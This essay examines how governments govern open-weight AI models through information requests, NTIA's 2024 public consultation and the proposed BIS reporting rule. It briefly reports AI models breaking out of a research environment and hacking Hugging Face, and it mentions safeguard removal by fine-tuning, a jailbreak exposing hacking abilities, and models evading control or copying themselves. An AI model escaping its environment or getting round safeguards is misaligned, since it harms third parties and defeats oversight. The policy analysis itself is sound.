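# Governing Open-Weight AI Models Through Information Requests and Public Consultation

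## Open-weight models and the ways a government can ask about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies, universities and hobbyists build on these models because they are cheap, run on private hardware and can be adapted to purposes the developer didn't foresee. People who want to do harm value them for much the same reasons. Governments that worry about this have often begun by asking questions, though it is far from obvious that questions can govern anything. They have asked developers how they manage the risks, the public about harms and benefits, and lately ordinary companies which models they have built into their products.

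The questions have become more urgent as the capability lag, the time between a leading closed model showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it, has shrunk. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. It now looks shorter for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's September finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits at roughly the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

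### What the public can download

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. Training adjusts billions of weights until the predictions improve, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone who has the resulting files and enough computing power can run the trained model, though the files don't include the method for training it.

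An open-source release must include information about how the model was made, which an open-weight release can omit. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says an open-source AI system must come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Most releases that newspapers call open source fall well short of this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code.

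For a government, a model's weights matter more than its label. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights are the component people need to repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little to stop them from doing so. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

A developer can also sell the use of a model while keeping the weights. Customers reach the model through an app, or from their own programs through an interface called an API, and it runs on servers the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then still watch and limit usage, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

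Other firms may still have some of them. A host stores a model's weights for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs the model on its own machines for paying customers. A deployer puts the model into a product or service. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company running models for others knows which models it serves, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. When a user runs the model on their own machine, there is no such company to arrange monitoring with.

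### The dual-use foundation model

The American vocabulary for the models that governments worry about comes from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A "dual-use foundation model" under that order is an AI model with five features:

1. It is trained on broad data, meaning material from many fields and not, say, one hospital's scans.
2. It generally uses self-supervision. The model learns by predicting missing parts of the data from the rest, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
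3. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
5. It exhibits, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The words "such as" introduce three examples of the fifth feature, so the list is not exhaustive. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

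The leading large language models have the first four features, though many smaller models in wide use have too few parameters. An outsider can usually confirm these features from a technical description. Dangerous ability has to be tested, and before release the developer is normally the only party who can do that, so a government applying the definition needs to ask. The definition also covers models whose developers have added technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. Together with the phrase about easy modification, this means that an open-weight model should be assessed by what it can do after outsiders have modified it.

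The size requirement is cruder. As NTIA acknowledges, AI researchers use "foundation model" without a minimum size, and not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses a different category, the "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones belong in that category.

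### Alteration and marginal risk

Developers use filters outside a model to block dangerous requests or answers, and they train the model itself to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why neither safeguard is dependable once the weights are public. Anyone who runs the model can switch off an external filter. The refusals are in the weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, can remove them. With enough data and effort this works on any model, so tamper-resistant training can at best increase the amount needed. Özcan and colleagues report that even seemingly harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

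A derivative model is a published model that someone has altered, compressed or merged with another. Compression usually means storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Derivatives can themselves be modified and published under other names in other countries, and a company may buy a product containing one without learning where it came from. A developer's account of its risk-management mechanisms (its tests, thresholds, safeguards, security measures and procedures for deciding on release) describes the original model and may not accurately describe its derivatives.

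To judge whether a given release makes the world more dangerous, Kapoor and colleagues proposed looking at its marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose. An analyst has to establish how much of the harm already occurs, how well existing defences work against it, and what the new model changes.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical troubleshooting knowledge of biology that a weapon-maker might need. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The release added little compared with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which were already free to download and performed about as well, though the score looks alarming on its own.

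Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release decision but a poor one for a series of releases, because every developer can reason this way and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increments that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial rise in total risk.

### Why release cannot be reversed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation then found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, they argue, OpenAI could not have replaced the downloaded copies.

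A developer cannot recall released weights because they are files that can be copied perfectly and run on a private machine without contacting the developer. A host can take a model down, which keeps it from many casual users, but people who already have it can keep using it and pass it on, including through peer-to-peer networks that no single company controls. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), so even a leading publisher of open weights accepts this point.

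Timing therefore matters a great deal when a government asks about an open-weight model. A question sent the week before release may still change what happens, but one sent a week later can only help people deal with the consequences.

### Five ways of asking

The least coercive way for a government to learn about a model is to make a voluntary request to its developer. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks companies developing advanced models to let it examine a new system for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Companies may lawfully decline, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the scheme. The examiners' findings go to security agencies, and the order gives the public no right to see them.

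In a request for comment, an agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may respond to some or all of the questions. Responding is voluntary. The main American example for open weights is NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA told commenters to leave out confidential and proprietary information because the comments would go on the public record, so a developer's unpublished test results are unlikely to appear in them.

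Legislatures can ask companies for documents. In April 2026 the two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models and sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. All three deploy models whose developers were in China. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a letter that CNBC had obtained, which requested "information and documents" on how the company evaluated and deployed Chinese systems. Such a letter does not by itself oblige anyone to answer, but a House committee can follow it with a subpoena, and defying a subpoena can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress. The committee sees the answers and chooses what to publish. In this case it published findings in November and kept one annex classified.

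A government can also make reporting compulsory. The fullest American design is *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September of that year. It would have covered American companies and anyone located in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or acquired a computing cluster above a set size. They would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter of these activities and of any planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions, to be answered within 30 days, about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

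The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The Defense Production Act would have kept their answers confidential unless the President found that withholding them would harm the national defence. The reporting requirement depended on computing power rather than openness, so a developer might have had to report before deciding whether to release the weights. The rule was still a proposal when the order it was based on was revoked.

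Finally, a law can require developers to publish information. California's 2025 frontier-AI statute, for example, requires the developers it covers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, among other things. Regulators, customers, rivals and would-be attackers can all read what is published. This gives outsiders a chance to check a developer's claims, but it also gives the developer a reason to write as little as the law allows.

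The channels suited to sensitive test results are mostly closed to the public, and respondents submit to the public ones only what they are willing to let anyone read.

### When asking counts as governing

A request helps to govern if it informs the authority, changes a release decision, or improves the response after release.

An informative answer must tell the authority something it needs and could not easily have found out for itself. Once a model is public, a competent agency can download it and test what it can do, but it still cannot see the training data, the developer's internal tests or the plans for the next model, so those are worth asking about. Developers cannot answer some questions. For example, they mostly do not know who is using a published model because, as Tse and colleagues stress, they can no longer observe or trace its use.

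Short of cancelling a release, a developer might delay it, remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model again, or give the model to a small group of testers first. It might do so before officials read any of its answers, simply because it knows it will have to give them. Such effects are real but hard to prove, because the developer may have had other reasons for the change.

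An improved response means that someone other than the developer acts sooner or better. For example, a host removes a harmful derivative, a software company repairs a flaw before attackers exploit it, or a deployer replaces a model it should not have trusted. A consultation may also be valuable because it gives citizens a say, but that is not governing in this sense.

Views differ on which of these effects to expect, and from whom. Some think government should consult first and restrict open release only on evidence of marginal risk. Others want developers to report before release, because the weights cannot be recalled afterward. A third group would leave open release unrestricted or encourage it, and sees the burden of official questions as itself a danger. Still others would focus on hosts, deployers and those who control exports rather than on the developer, especially when the developer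 is abroad.

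## The view that government should consult first and restrict only on evidence

The harms of a ban on publishing model weights are easy to foresee. Small companies would lose models they can afford, hospitals would lose models they can run without sending patient records to anyone, and academic researchers would lose most of the capable models whose internals they can study. The benefits are much harder to predict because they depend on what the models can do, how much of that a closed model or a search engine already offers, and whether a developer in another country would release something similar anyway. People who hold the consult-first view think a government should learn these things before it forbids a release, starting by asking the people who build, study and use the models. They generally accept that some future model could be too dangerous to publish.

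NTIA developed this view in the most detail because Section 4.6 of President Biden's October 2023 order required the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to hold a public consultation on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA then had to report to the President on the models' risks, benefits and implications, and to recommend policy. Section 4.6 gave it no power to restrict a model or require developers to respond.

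### What NTIA asked

In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment containing about forty questions in nine groups. It accepted responses until 27 March, a period that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) considered too short.

The first group dealt with the meaning of "widely available", a phrase the order didn't define. NTIA asked, "Should 'wide availability' of model weights be defined by level of distribution?" and suggested 10,000 or a million recipients as possible thresholds. The answer could decide whether a rule would cover a leaked model, or one that a developer had shared with a few thousand researchers. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, avoided a fixed count in its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) and preferred to judge each model by its risks and degree of openness. Meta (2024) suggested reserving the term for models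 that are both open to everyone and among the most advanced. Under that definition, a less advanced model wouldn't be widely available even if it had ten million downloads. NTIA eventually applied the term to weights that a developer has released openly to the public, and set no number.

The next groups of questions covered risks and benefits. NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources", which made marginal risk part of the consultation from the start. It asked about privacy, civil rights, infrastructure and defence, and then about how open weights might benefit competition, science and national security. It also asked whether publishing other parts of a model alongside the weights would change the answers.

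On safeguards, NTIA asked which tests can reveal a model's dangers, how developers can keep weights from leaking, and which components an outside tester needs to see. It also asked whether there were "ways to regain control over" weights that had already become widely available, and what those methods would cost.

NTIA next asked about law and business, covering licences, competition and the lessons of open-source software. The longest group of questions was about what governments and companies could do, through voluntary or compulsory measures, and included "Should hosting services host models that do not meet certain safety standards?" NTIA then asked whether a threshold such as 10^26 computational operations would remain a useful way to identify risky models, and finally invited people to raise anything it had missed.

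### How the answers differed

The most important question for later policy was probably how long an open model takes to match a closed one. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate, but its reasons were odd. It cited whether customers download Llama 2 directly or use it through a cloud service, how complicated their application is, and how experienced they are. These factors affect how quickly someone can put a model to use, but they have little to do with when an open model will catch up with a closed one.

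Others did offer estimates, and NTIA's report on the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), lists several in an endnote. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated a lag of about 18 months from benchmark scores. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Llama 2 had taken only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought the lag might grow. His *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) pointed out that training costs were heading past $1 billion, that leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and that good training data was becoming scarce. The French company Mistral had just withheld the weights of its best model. Stability AI's view has held up better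 so far, since the lag on prominent benchmarks had fallen below a year by early 2026.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University instead told NTIA that the best way to estimate the lag might be to ask developers directly about their models and release plans, although they "may not have the will or obligation" to reply. This is a problem for anyone who would rely on consultation, because the people who knew most did not have to answer.

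Respondents disagreed about how open weights affect American security because they were comparing open release with different alternatives. Withers, who mainly compared it with a world in which rivals have to train their own models, argued that open weights "do not differentially bolster" the United States, because everyone can download them. Rivals may even gain more, as they have weaker models of their own and export controls limit the chips they can buy. SIIA saw a "soft power" benefit in spreading American models abroad. Meta compared open release with a world in which everyone else uses the rivals' models, warning that other countries would supply models if American companies stopped publishing theirs. Both comparisons are reasonable, and NTIA's report lists one effect as a risk and the other as a benefit without deciding which is larger.

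Companies also tended to present their own way of releasing models as the safe one. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were using its closed models, and said this would have been impossible had the weights been public. In response to the same part of the request, Meta said that closed weights can leak or be stolen, after which only the developer knows enough to limit the harm. NTIA also inferred from OpenAI's account that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones are available.

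Recommendations for the government ranged from prohibition to no action. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The title of the Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) states the opposite position. OpenAI's position was between these. It wanted developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks before any release, and to test open-weight models after modifying them as a malicious user might. But although it made its money from closed models, it said there was not yet enough evidence either to rule out such risks or to be certain that they were imminent. NTIA's conclusion was similar.

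### How NTIA weighed the evidence

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, and based its July 2024 report largely on what it heard. Commenters generally agreed that it should look at marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, had urged this in a submission that defined marginal risk much as Kapoor and colleagues had. NTIA made the test stricter, and applied it to benefits too. To count as marginal, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

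1. Its size differs between models with open weights and comparable models with closed weights.
2. It is greater than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the order's definition, which NTIA took to include those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the effects of models already in circulation.

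NTIA added that this was no excuse for publishing an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones existed. It then went through five areas.

The first was public safety. NTIA concluded that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already offered. It thought this could change as models got better at multi-step reasoning or were trained on specialised data. It didn't expect built-in safeguards to help much, and cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. It was also uncertain about the effect on hacking. Attackers might gain, but defenders could use the same models, and outsiders could examine open weights for flaws and check developers' claims about them.

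On geopolitics, NTIA worried that hostile states would use American weights for military research and so get around the limits on chip exports. It also hoped that allies and developing countries would build on American models rather than rivals'. Much of this analysis assumed that American open models were ahead of most foreign ones. That assumption has not held up well, and two years later House committees were investigating American companies for using Chinese models.

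The clearest evidence of harm concerned social risks. People were already using open image generators to make sexual abuse material of children and intimate images of real people without their consent. NTIA judged that open weights had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older software posed. But as NTIA acknowledged, this harm was coming from models too small to meet the order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the main models involved, has only 860 million parameters.

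NTIA thought open weights would help small companies build products but would probably do little to reduce the dominance of the few firms that can train leading models. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while a proposed national computing resource for researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years.

The last area NTIA considered was uncertainty. Openness lets more people use a technology, so it tends to increase both its good and bad effects, including ones nobody thought to test for. For example, deepfakes are a worry when a foreign government uses them against an election, but they create a different problem when schoolchildren everywhere can make them of their classmates.

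### Three options and an undecided verdict

One of the three policies NTIA considered was to restrict open weights, for example through export controls, licences or a staged release in which access widens as evidence comes in. This might keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and hostile states. But it would slow safety research, could drive talent abroad, and would achieve much less if other countries kept publishing weights. It might also be unconstitutional. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as courts have held it protects some computer code. Meta cited early American limits on exporting the encryption in web browsers, saying that they had been counterproductive and that the government later rolled many of them back.

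The government could instead accept open release, or promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least, but officials would find it harder to understand new dangers or prepare for them.

NTIA chose the remaining option, to monitor the models continuously and build the ability to respond. It acknowledged that the government would have to spend a good deal, that companies would face new obligations, and that compelled disclosures might expose their secrets. But the country would keep the benefits of openness while experts prepared for a time when a restriction might be justified.

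The report found that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. Most research on models' abilities used models that were already public, which provides a baseline but can't measure what the next release would add. The models were also changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate with confidence. Even if a future model's abilities could be predicted perfectly, its marginal effects would be extremely difficult to quantify because they depend on what people do with it.

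NTIA argued that a prohibition would make this ignorance worse by cutting off the research that produces better evidence. I think this is the most persuasive part of its case. In the Llama 2 experiment, for example, having the weights let outsiders learn how cheaply they could strip out safeguards.

The weakness is in the third condition. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so evidence about future releases must be indirect, and a government that insists on direct proof will never have it in time. NTIA addressed this by using closed models to predict what open ones would later do.

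### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA set out its monitoring programme as a cycle of three steps, starting with collecting evidence. The government would standardise testing methods, pay for research and, "if appropriate", compel audits, disclosures and transparency. In the detailed recommendation, NTIA added that the government could compel these only if it had the legal authority, which NTIA didn't identify. Two months later, the Commerce Department tried to get some of this information through its proposed reporting rule.

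The audits would concentrate on closed models, particularly those more capable than the best open ones. If open models tend to match closed models' abilities some months later, testing today's best closed model shows what people will soon be able to download. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, to do much of this work. NTIA also wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible.

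For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set thresholds and list possible responses in advance, then evaluate the evidence against the thresholds. An important measurement is the capability lag, the time open models take to match a closed model's abilities, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January and an open model is due to match it in October. The government has nine months to notice the ability, agree that it matters and bring a restriction into force. If it needs ten, the restriction comes too late for the first open model. NTIA's own inquiry took nine months from the order to the report.

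Officials would also need better ways to decide which models to watch. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, though only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. The agency proposed considering ten factors, including a model's training data, number of users and measured abilities.

The third step is to act once the indicators cross their thresholds and the marginal risk substantially outweighs the marginal benefit. The government might forbid publication entirely, allow public access only through a company's servers, or require hosting platforms to keep certain weights off their sites. NTIA thought such restrictions should require significant evidence. It expected that other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters for fraudulent email, would often work better.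 It also admitted that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, so the programme would have to begin by hiring people.

### One risk, from test to response

An appendix to the report works through the example of a risk that AI models let more people build a weapon, making a malicious person inside the country more likely to succeed. The evaluators track how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. To assess both, experts test leading open and closed models and judge how much help they add, including whether they suggest substitutes that are easier to buy.

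The grid below shows NTIA's illustrative responses. W means restricting open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. M means restricting materials. F means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

| Source of the materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
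|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | W, M or F | W, M or F | W, M or F | M or F |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | M |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | W | W | No action | No action |

Suppose the experts find that someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The grid's options are W or M. If the government chooses M and requires buyers and sellers to obtain licences, the case moves to the bottom row, where no further action is needed and developers can keep publishing weights. If a better model then makes it possible for a hobbyist to build the weapon a year later, the only response left in the grid is to restrict the models, because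 the materials are already heavily regulated.

NTIA meant the template to show how decisions might work, and left the actual thresholds to specialists. The responsible agency could also reject the listed responses. Even so, officials who fill in the template have to state beforehand what finding would change their minds, which addresses the common complaint that governments waiting for evidence will never find it sufficient.

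The template doesn't specify how often the experts must test or how soon an agency must act on their findings, and W works only on weights that are still private.

### When the proof would arrive

NTIA admitted that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". If the first dangerous model is closed and the government tests it promptly, officials will have the evidence while the developer can still control access, and they will have time to prepare. But if that model is open, the evidence will come too late to prevent its spread.

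Closed models may be the least reliable preview for specialised open models, which needn't follow a closed model at all. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open-weight model for working with DNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. It wanted the government to prepare export controls in case they were needed, rather than impose them immediately. NTIA reached roughly the same position.

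### What became of the recommendations

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that attention would now turn to how the new administration handled the projects the order had started. NTIA had already completed its task under section 4.6. Its report was advice to the President, so there was no monitoring rule to repeal, but the revocation removed the policy behind the monitoring programme.

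The government also seemed likely to lose its main testing body, the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the repeal left the future of the institute, which then had about 30 people, in doubt. The institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later in 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

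Parts of NTIA's advice reappeared in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Hastings, the plan aims to encourage open-weight models and build up the country's ability to evaluate AI. It also aims to remove "red tape and onerous regulations", which leaves little room for compelled audits. The executive order of June 2026, with its classified cyber tests, went further towards NTIA's second step. But the order relies on voluntary access, whereas NTIA had wanted officials to agree in advance on a set of responses that included restricting the weights.

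## The view that developers must report before they release

NTIA was prepared to wait for evidence, although it admitted that the evidence might come only after a dangerous model was public. Others argue that, because of this risk, governments must make developers answer questions before release. They reason that nobody can recall published weights, and that before publication only the developer knows how the model performed in its tests. A developer keen to launch also has a reason to withhold bad results.

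People who accept this still disagree about what the government should do with the reports. The Biden administration planned to collect them and let the developer decide whether to release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares advanced AI models to aircraft and proposes that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. He had previously asked only for transparency, because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview have now shown that the dangers are real.

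### How well the argument holds up

In June 2026, Amazon warned US officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and imposed export controls that led the company to take both offline. Whether or not this was wise, it was possible only because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the weights had been public, Amazon's warning would have come too late for Anthropic to withdraw the models.

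Supporters of open weights agree that release is irreversible, but many see this as an advantage. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), they like that no single company can control who uses an open model or how. A business that has downloaded one does not need to worry that the developer will withdraw it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for prior scrutiny only when a model might be dangerous, which is why every serious proposal includes a threshold.

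For the most part, only the developer knows the test results before release, but it may not know very much either, because it has results only for the tests it chose to run. Rules that specify the tests in advance can also go wrong, as Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei says that with a fixed list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. A government that writes its questions years ahead could have the same problem, and would find them harder to change.

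Developers do sometimes volunteer bad news, which qualifies the claim about incentives. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules. OpenAI also said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI kept its best weights private, and it was explaining itself after an incident at another firm. The case for compulsory reporting rests on the developers that would not volunteer anything, and with open weights, one such developer could be enough to justify it.

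Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, has doubts about making release the main checkpoint. She told Axios that companies have such strong incentives to launch fast that any test or approval required before release could easily be rushed. She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. These assessments would also cover models that a company uses internally or that a thief might steal.

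Her suggestion seems right for closed models, which a developer can still restrict after launch. It is less satisfactory for open models, because a bad finding can't change who has the weights after they are published. Developers would have to supplement quarterly assessments with some advance notice of an open release.

### Section 4.2 and the January 2024 survey

The first American attempt at compulsory reporting was section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 order. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown that they intended to. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information about industries that matter to national defence,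 though whether the Act extends this far is a separate legal question.

The Bureau of Industry and Security got the job and started with a survey. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, it sent compulsory questions to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau later confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected the kinds of information that section 4.2(a) called for. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how candid they were or whether any developer changed its plans because of the survey. Still, the survey showed that the government could send AI companies compulsory questions within three months and get answers.

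But a single survey quickly goes out of date, and this one reached only companies the Bureau already knew about. The rule the Bureau proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to come forward themselves and to answer the questions repeatedly. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only changes.

Section 4.2 also directed the department to propose a separate rule for American companies that rent out computing power, requiring them to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. This might have alerted officials to an unfamiliar developer, but the minimum report did not include test results or release plans. The rule also would not have covered anyone training on their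 own chips in China.

### How the proposed rule would have worked

The Bureau's rule covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any computing cluster whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits per second and that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second when training AI.

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the training would take some weeks. The cluster trigger therefore covered organisations that could carry out a reportable training run fairly soon, even if they had not announced one. The Bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

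The duty applied to businesses, universities and research centres, and to American companies' foreign branches, but not to companies organised and operating abroad.

| What the organisation had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the Bureau of covered activities, including those planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer the Bureau's detailed questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
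| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days of being told |
| Clarify an answer | Within 7 days, unless the Bureau granted an extension |
| Confirm that it had nothing to report | Each quarter for seven quarters after its last covered activity |

A company could first notify the Bureau in a short email, but would have provided most of the information in its answers to the Bureau's questions. Those questions had to cover training plans, the security of the weights and red-team results, as well as who owned and held the weights, how the company protected the training itself from attack, and what it had done in response to the tests. In its notice, the Bureau was especially interested in tests of whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The Bureau could also ask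 about anything else relevant to a model's safety or to national security.

The Bureau justified the draft mainly as a study of the defence industry. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could get reliable models, and whether the country needed to prepare for enemies using them. This is why the draft focuses on training and security and barely covers publication.

### What officials would have learned about an open release

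In 2024, officials might have learned nothing about open-weight models from such reports. The Bureau acknowledged that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below its threshold for models, and these include the open-weight ones. A developer with a big enough computing cluster would still have had to report, and the questions referred to "any" dual-use foundation models. But the Bureau also wrote that it intended the duty to apply to models that met its technical conditions, so it isn't clear that such a developer would have had to describe a smaller open model.

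Suppose instead that a company is planning a model well above the threshold. Training will start on 1 September, and the company hopes to publish the weights in January. The notification due on 15 April covers the period to 15 October, so it has to mention the training run. If the Bureau sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due by 31 May. Officials then know, three months before training begins, that a very large model is coming and who will hold the weights. They couldn't have got this useful information by waiting for the release, but they can't learn how dangerous the model is because it doesn't exist yet.

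The company files again in July and October. Training finishes at the end of November, the red team works through December, and the company publishes the weights on 10 January. The company answers the questions that follow the October notification too early to include the test results. The next notification is due on 15 January, after which the Bureau sends more questions and the company has another 30 days to answer. The results could easily reach the government in the middle of February, a month after the weights were published.

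The Bureau could have avoided this by asking about release plans under its final category and then following up, or the company could have volunteered the results. But the rule did not make an upcoming release a trigger for reporting. The question about protecting weights also fits open-weight developers badly, because that protection matters a great deal before publication and hardly at all afterwards.

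A more basic gap is that the rule required companies to hand over test results but not to run any tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon could truthfully answer that it had no results, and it might even prefer not to check. For a report to be informative, somebody has to set a minimum standard of testing.

A report could not by itself have delayed a release, because the rule imposed no waiting period and gave the Bureau no power to withhold approval. A company could have reported alarming results one day and published the weights the next. Officials who saw the results in time could have tried to persuade the company to wait, or looked for authority in another law, as they did with export controls in the Fable case. A company might also have postponed a release to prepare better answers. Such delays were possible, but they depended on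 the officials' speed and the company's goodwill, and the argument for mandatory reporting began with the worry that companies may lack goodwill.

### Costs, secrecy and the end of the rule

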